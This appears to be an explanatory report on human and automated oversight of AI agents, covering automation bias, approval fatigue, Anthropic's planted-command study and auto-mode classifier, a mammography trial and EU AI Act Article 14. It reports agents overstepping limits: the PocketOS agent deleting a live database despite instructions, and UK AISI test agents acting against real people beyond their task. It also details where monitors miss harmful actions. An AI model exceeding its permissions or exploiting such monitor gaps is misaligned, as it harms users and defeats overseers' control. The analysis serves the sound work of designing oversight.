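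On the reasoning questions, people who saw the highlighting were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. But they tended to follow good advice less, and their appropriate reliance overall did not clearly improve. A model may give a word a low probability only because several other words would have worked as well, so highlighting can draw attention to harmless choices of wording. A plain reminder to verify the advice worked better on the reasoning questions, reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance, but it did not improve appropriate reliance for the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore such a reminder.

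Some studies in the 2023 survey found that confidence displays also increased workload, and one found that unreliable cues led people to trust a system too much. Okamura and Yamada instead showed a cue only when a person seemed to be relying on the system too much or too little, and people who received these cues did better than those who saw the system's performance all the time. This spares users constant information, but the system needs a good estimate of its own accuracy to time the cues.

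Explanations help when they make an error easier to see. In the largest comparison by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 340 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the suggested path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The path made no difference on small or medium mazes, but on large ones people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze.

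Explanations that took less effort to use reduced over-reliance more. A written list of moves was harder to use than a highlighted path, because people had to trace each move on the maze. This difference in effort may also account for a seemingly conflicting study in the 2023 survey, in which explanations helped less on harder tasks. An explanation saves no effort if it gets harder to check along with the task.

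The maze explanations also always showed a broken path when the answer was wrong, but an AI model can give a plausible reason for a wrong merge. Too much explanation can also hide errors. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its mistakes. Of the two meta-analyses of human–AI pairs, the earlier one found that explanations had no significant effect, while the update found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers.

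**Practice with failures** should give users a realistic idea of how often a system errs and what its errors look like. There is less evidence for this. In the 2023 survey, one study found that a training phase helped calibrate trust, while another found that teaching people how a system worked helped less than explanations during use. Schuler's experiment shows that practice can work slowly. For students whose alarms were right 67 per cent of the time, the best strategy was to follow every alarm without checking. The share they followed this way rose from 34 per cent in the first quarter to only 54 per cent in the last, even though they had seen dozens of alarms with immediate feedback.

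Practice is harder to arrange with an agent that fails once in 100 jobs, because a supervisor would rarely see a failure unless the company planted more. If it plants errors in a fifth of the jobs, she may learn to recognise them but expect far too many in real work, so the company would also have to tell her the true error rate. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Schuler found that people with information about an alarm's accuracy adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those without it.

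**Requiring users to give their own answer first** prevents them from simply adopting the system's. This is one of several methods called cognitive forcing functions; another is making people wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so users may well resist these methods.

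People who answer a question before seeing a system's advice can still use that advice poorly. Bo and colleagues' participants all answered first, getting 36 per cent of the reasoning questions right alone and 46 per cent after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. One group, which received hints that supported an answer without stating it, was better at rejecting wrong advice but needed significantly more time. If the customer agent's supervisor worked out every merge herself, she would have little reason to use an agent, so answering first suits a small sample or the decisions with the highest stakes.

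**Tools that make checking easier** change how the rule applies. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and people couldn't check them, they ignored many. Once they could look at the evidence, they ignored far fewer, even when looking took more effort. But when the researchers increased the workload of their other task, people went back to ignoring alarms, so these tools are of limited use to people who have no attention to spare.

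Suppose a new screen shows the two customer records next to the email that prompted the merge, and this cuts the cost of a check from $30 to $5. For the upgraded agent on small jobs, a check that catches 60 per cent of errors prevents an average loss of $12, so checking is worthwhile again. But a quick look may catch only the obvious errors. If it catches 20 per cent, it prevents an average loss of $4, which is less than the check costs.

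## Ways to oversee systems that act on their own

The checking rule is meant for a supervisor who examines a finished output. An agent that updates a customer database takes hundreds of actions before it finishes, and some take effect immediately, so the company also has to decide when a person should check its work. The table compares four ways to oversee such an agent.

| Arrangement | What it catches best | What it costs | As tasks get longer |
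|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Single harmful actions, before they happen | An interruption at every step | Requests pile up and attention falls |
| Approving a plan | Wrong goals and methods | One careful reading | The plan covers less of what the agent ends up doing |
| Watching and interrupting | Errors that build up over many steps | Attention throughout the work | There is more to follow, and fast errors are over before anyone looks |
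| Automated checking, with a person called in for exceptions | Harmful actions of a kind the check recognises | Computing, false alarms and setting the rules | The check doesn't tire, but its misses add up |

A company can combine them, for example by having the supervisor approve the plan and leaving the individual merges to an automated check.

### Approving steps and approving plans

If a supervisor spends 15 seconds approving each step an agent takes, 100 steps take her 25 minutes and 1,000 take more than four hours. She also sees each step in isolation. A request to merge two customer records may look reasonable even if the agent is matching customers by email address, which will wrongly combine the records of every couple who share one.

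A plan would show that method, and it takes about as long to read for 10,000 merges as for 100. But it can't cover problems the agent discovers later. A plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task would hardly have mentioned deleting a live database. Longer tasks involve more unexpected problems, so the agent should ask for approval again when it departs from the plan. This helps only if the agent, or something monitoring it, recognises the departure.

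According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of single permission requests but reject 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. The figure alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they found a danger in it.

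Users' settings are better evidence that approving each step tires people. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

### A test with planted commands

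To measure whether people catch dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

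The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

The decline fits the research on vigilance, but fatigue may not be the only cause. People who click quickly through requests reach their fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may have made up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous command late.

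The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose and less reason to know which files mattered. A developer working on her own project would probably look harder at a command that could delete her work. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and every session contained a dangerous command, whereas most developers encounter such commands far less often. The real detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent.

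Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands. The result is much weaker evidence about subtle errors, such as a plausible but wrong merge.

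Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

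These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the system flags. Suppose it flags 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of automated ones. Counting only the flagged cases, serious harm would then appear in at least 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all automated ones. The automated sessions' advantage would disappear. People also choose their own settings, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work.

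### Watching and interrupting

Watching an agent as it works is well suited to catching errors that no single step reveals. A supervisor who sees that the agent has merged 3,000 of 20,000 customer records in a morning may realise that the company can't have that many duplicates, even though each merge looked plausible. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this kind of oversight, since they approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often.

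The damage an agent does before its supervisor notices an error depends on how often she checks it. Suppose she oversees ten agents, each changing ten records a minute, and checks one agent a minute, so she returns to each one every ten minutes. If an agent starts to get every record wrong at a random moment, it will spoil 50 records on average before her next check, and up to 100. With twenty agents, these numbers double. They are optimistic for an agent that rarely makes errors, because she may not recognise the problem the first time she looks.

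No realistic schedule of checks would have caught the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Monitoring therefore works best when harm builds up slowly or can be undone. It also requires a record of what the agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

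### Automated checks that call in a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Everything else goes to a second AI model, which judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

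If this model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. The program asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and it stops if there is no user to ask. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone.

The checking model first makes a quick pass that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever that pass flagged.

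| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using, and the second from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both passes could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has strengthened the check since then.

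In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An instruction to "tidy up the duplicates" in a customer database doesn't make clear whether the agent may delete records. Precise instructions therefore help the checking model as well as the agent.

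An automated check doesn't get bored, but even a constant miss rate becomes a problem on long tasks. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check misses 17 per cent of those. The chance that at least one harmful action gets through is about 16 per cent over 1,000 actions and 82 per cent over 10,000. A company that gives its agent tasks ten times as long needs a better check or a lower rate of harmful actions to keep the risk per task the same.

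Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that someone who reads every request carefully may be worse off with the automated check. The comparison with the testers applies only to people who read less carefully, who are probably the majority.

### When two checks miss the same errors

The company might hope that a person and an automated check together would catch nearly everything. The experiment with planted commands can roughly test this because it recorded how both responded to the same commands.

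| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six commands that the other check missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937 and let 110 through. If the two checks had missed commands independently of each other, about 100 would be expected to get through both (910 × 116 / 1,053).

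The extra ten misses come from overlapping errors. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the check.

The overlap between the testers' errors and those of the automated check only partly explains why human review added so little. The testers also caught few commands of any kind, so even if their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught only 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. A reviewer who caught 60 per cent of commands, independently of the check, would have stopped about 70 of the 116.

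When two checks tend to miss the same errors, the share that gets past both rises by a larger factor if the checks are good. If each misses 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent when their misses are independent and 10 per cent when they miss exactly the same ones. A second check may also weaken the first. A supervisor who knows that software has already approved a merge may look at it less closely than the testers looked at their commands.

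Giving the checkers different information can reduce the overlap. Anthropic's checking model receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to accept a mistake. When the researchers included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the model got worse at catching agents that had overstepped. For the customer database, a reviewer could compare proposed merges with payment records instead of the emails the agent used.

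### Directing human effort by predicted risk

AI can also help decide which cases people should examine most closely. A Swedish trial tested this in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally examine every woman's X-ray images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

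*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their own reading.

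| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

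With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers per woman. The difference in the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20 per cent, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase above 18 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

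The risk scores may have helped by showing radiologists how common cancer was among the images they were reading. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. This uses the low-prevalence effect, since people find more targets when they expect them. But the trial tested the scores, the marks and the new division of readings together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

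The radiologists used their own judgement when the system flagged a case. It flagged 1.2 per cent of examinations as extra-high risk, and the instructions were to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists called back only 38.9 per cent.

This approach gives the least human attention to cases the AI system underrates. Any cancer with a low score had one reader instead of two. Screening with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 under standard reading. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a higher overall detection rate can hide gaps of this kind.

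A company could score its agent's merges in the same way and have a second person review the riskiest 7 per cent. In the trial, though, a radiologist still looked at every image, and the AI system took no action of its own. If the agent makes more merges than the supervisor can review, she would have to leave most of the low-risk ones unread, which goes further than the trial did. She should then check a random sample of them to find out which errors the scores miss.

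### Limits, reversible actions and autonomy in stages

Limits on a system's actions work even when nobody is paying attention. A company could give an agent a database account that can't delete records, or cap each run at 500 changes. The PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, but it had the access to run them. Withholding a permission is more reliable than giving an instruction because it doesn't require the agent to interpret the situation correctly.

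Limits also block useful work, and users tend to loosen them when this happens, as the broad approval rules in Claude Code show. Anthropic therefore suspends some of the broadest rules while the automated check is on. It also designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command herself or switch to another mode.

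Making actions reversible gives people time to find mistakes. For example, an agent could hide a customer's record for 30 days before the database erases it. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $2,000 if it becomes permanent and $50 if someone reverses it in time. If the company finds 90 per cent of wrong deletions within the 30 days, the average cost falls from $2,000 to $245. If it finds only 10 per cent, the average is still $1,805, so reversibility saves little unless the company also has a way to notice errors.

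Some effects also spread beyond the system where the agent acted. For example, restoring a hidden record won't recall a letter that told the customer her account had closed. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when the agent takes it. A command that discards unsaved changes to a program is harmless when there are none, so Anthropic's check first looks for unsaved work.

Limits don't have to be permanent. A company can start an agent with little autonomy and extend it as evidence accumulates. For the merges, the stages might look like this:

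| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose merges for the supervisor to make | 300 correct proposals in a row |
| 2 | Make up to 50 merges a run, all reversible | 1,200 correct merges in a row |
| 3 | Make any number of reversible merges, with random checks | Continued good results |

With perfect checks, 300 correct proposals in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 1,200 correct merges in a row give the same confidence that it is below 0.25 per cent. If the supervisor misses some errors, she needs longer runs. She has to count the errors she corrects, because at a later stage they would have reached the database. The results apply only to this version of the agent and this kind of work. A good record on merges does not justify allowing permanent deletions, and a new model should go back to an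 earlier stage until it has its own record.

The company also needs a rule for withdrawing autonomy. California banned Waymo's cars from driving on freeways while they kept running on city streets. Claude Code automatically returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how the tests were designed. It resumed most testing after the first phase of this work.

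Measured performance is a good basis for extending autonomy when errors are common enough to be counted. In the Swedish trial, for instance, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women found that detection had not fallen. But 1,200 correct merges would probably not reveal an error that occurs once in 100,000 merges and destroys the database. The company has to rely on permissions and backups to protect against such errors, however good the agent's record is.

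### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but a customer database agent probably would not.

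The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
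- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who each catch 60 per cent of false matches would together catch 84 per cent if their errors were independent. They will catch fewer if the same resemblance misleads both, and research has found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

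None of these duties applies yet. The duties for systems used in the listed high-risk areas were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law that summer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). They will now take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission said the new dates would help ensure that technical standards were in place first.

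The main objection to laws that require human oversight of algorithms is that people do it badly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that most research shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms, so requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and policymakers escape responsibility for the harm algorithms cause.

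The testers' 13.6 per cent catch rate for dangerous commands supports this objection, but the Swedish radiologists' results are evidence against applying it to all human oversight. The radiologists were specialists, had a manageable number of decisions to make and rejected most of the system's strongest warnings. Human oversight can work when the task suits people, but answering a stream of permission requests doesn't suit them. Article 14 allows better arrangements, because it lets providers build safeguards into the system and doesn't require a person to approve every action.

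Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty concerning automation bias is weaker. The law requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and a provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Earlier research found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. The organisation that uses the system also controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and working conditions. Article 26 requires that organisation to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not explicitly mention the bias.

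Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. They also warn that a provider that worries only about over-reliance may encourage overseers to reject good advice. Enforcement would be difficult because a single wrong decision doesn't prove that someone relied too much on a system, and in areas such as hiring, people may disagree about what the right decision was.

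Where organisations know the right answers, they could test their overseers with planted errors, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They would also need to include correct outputs to measure how often overseers reject good advice. The results would give regulators the repeated decisions that Laux and Ruschemeier say a finding of bias usually requires, and would show whether the oversight works before a serious case depends on it.
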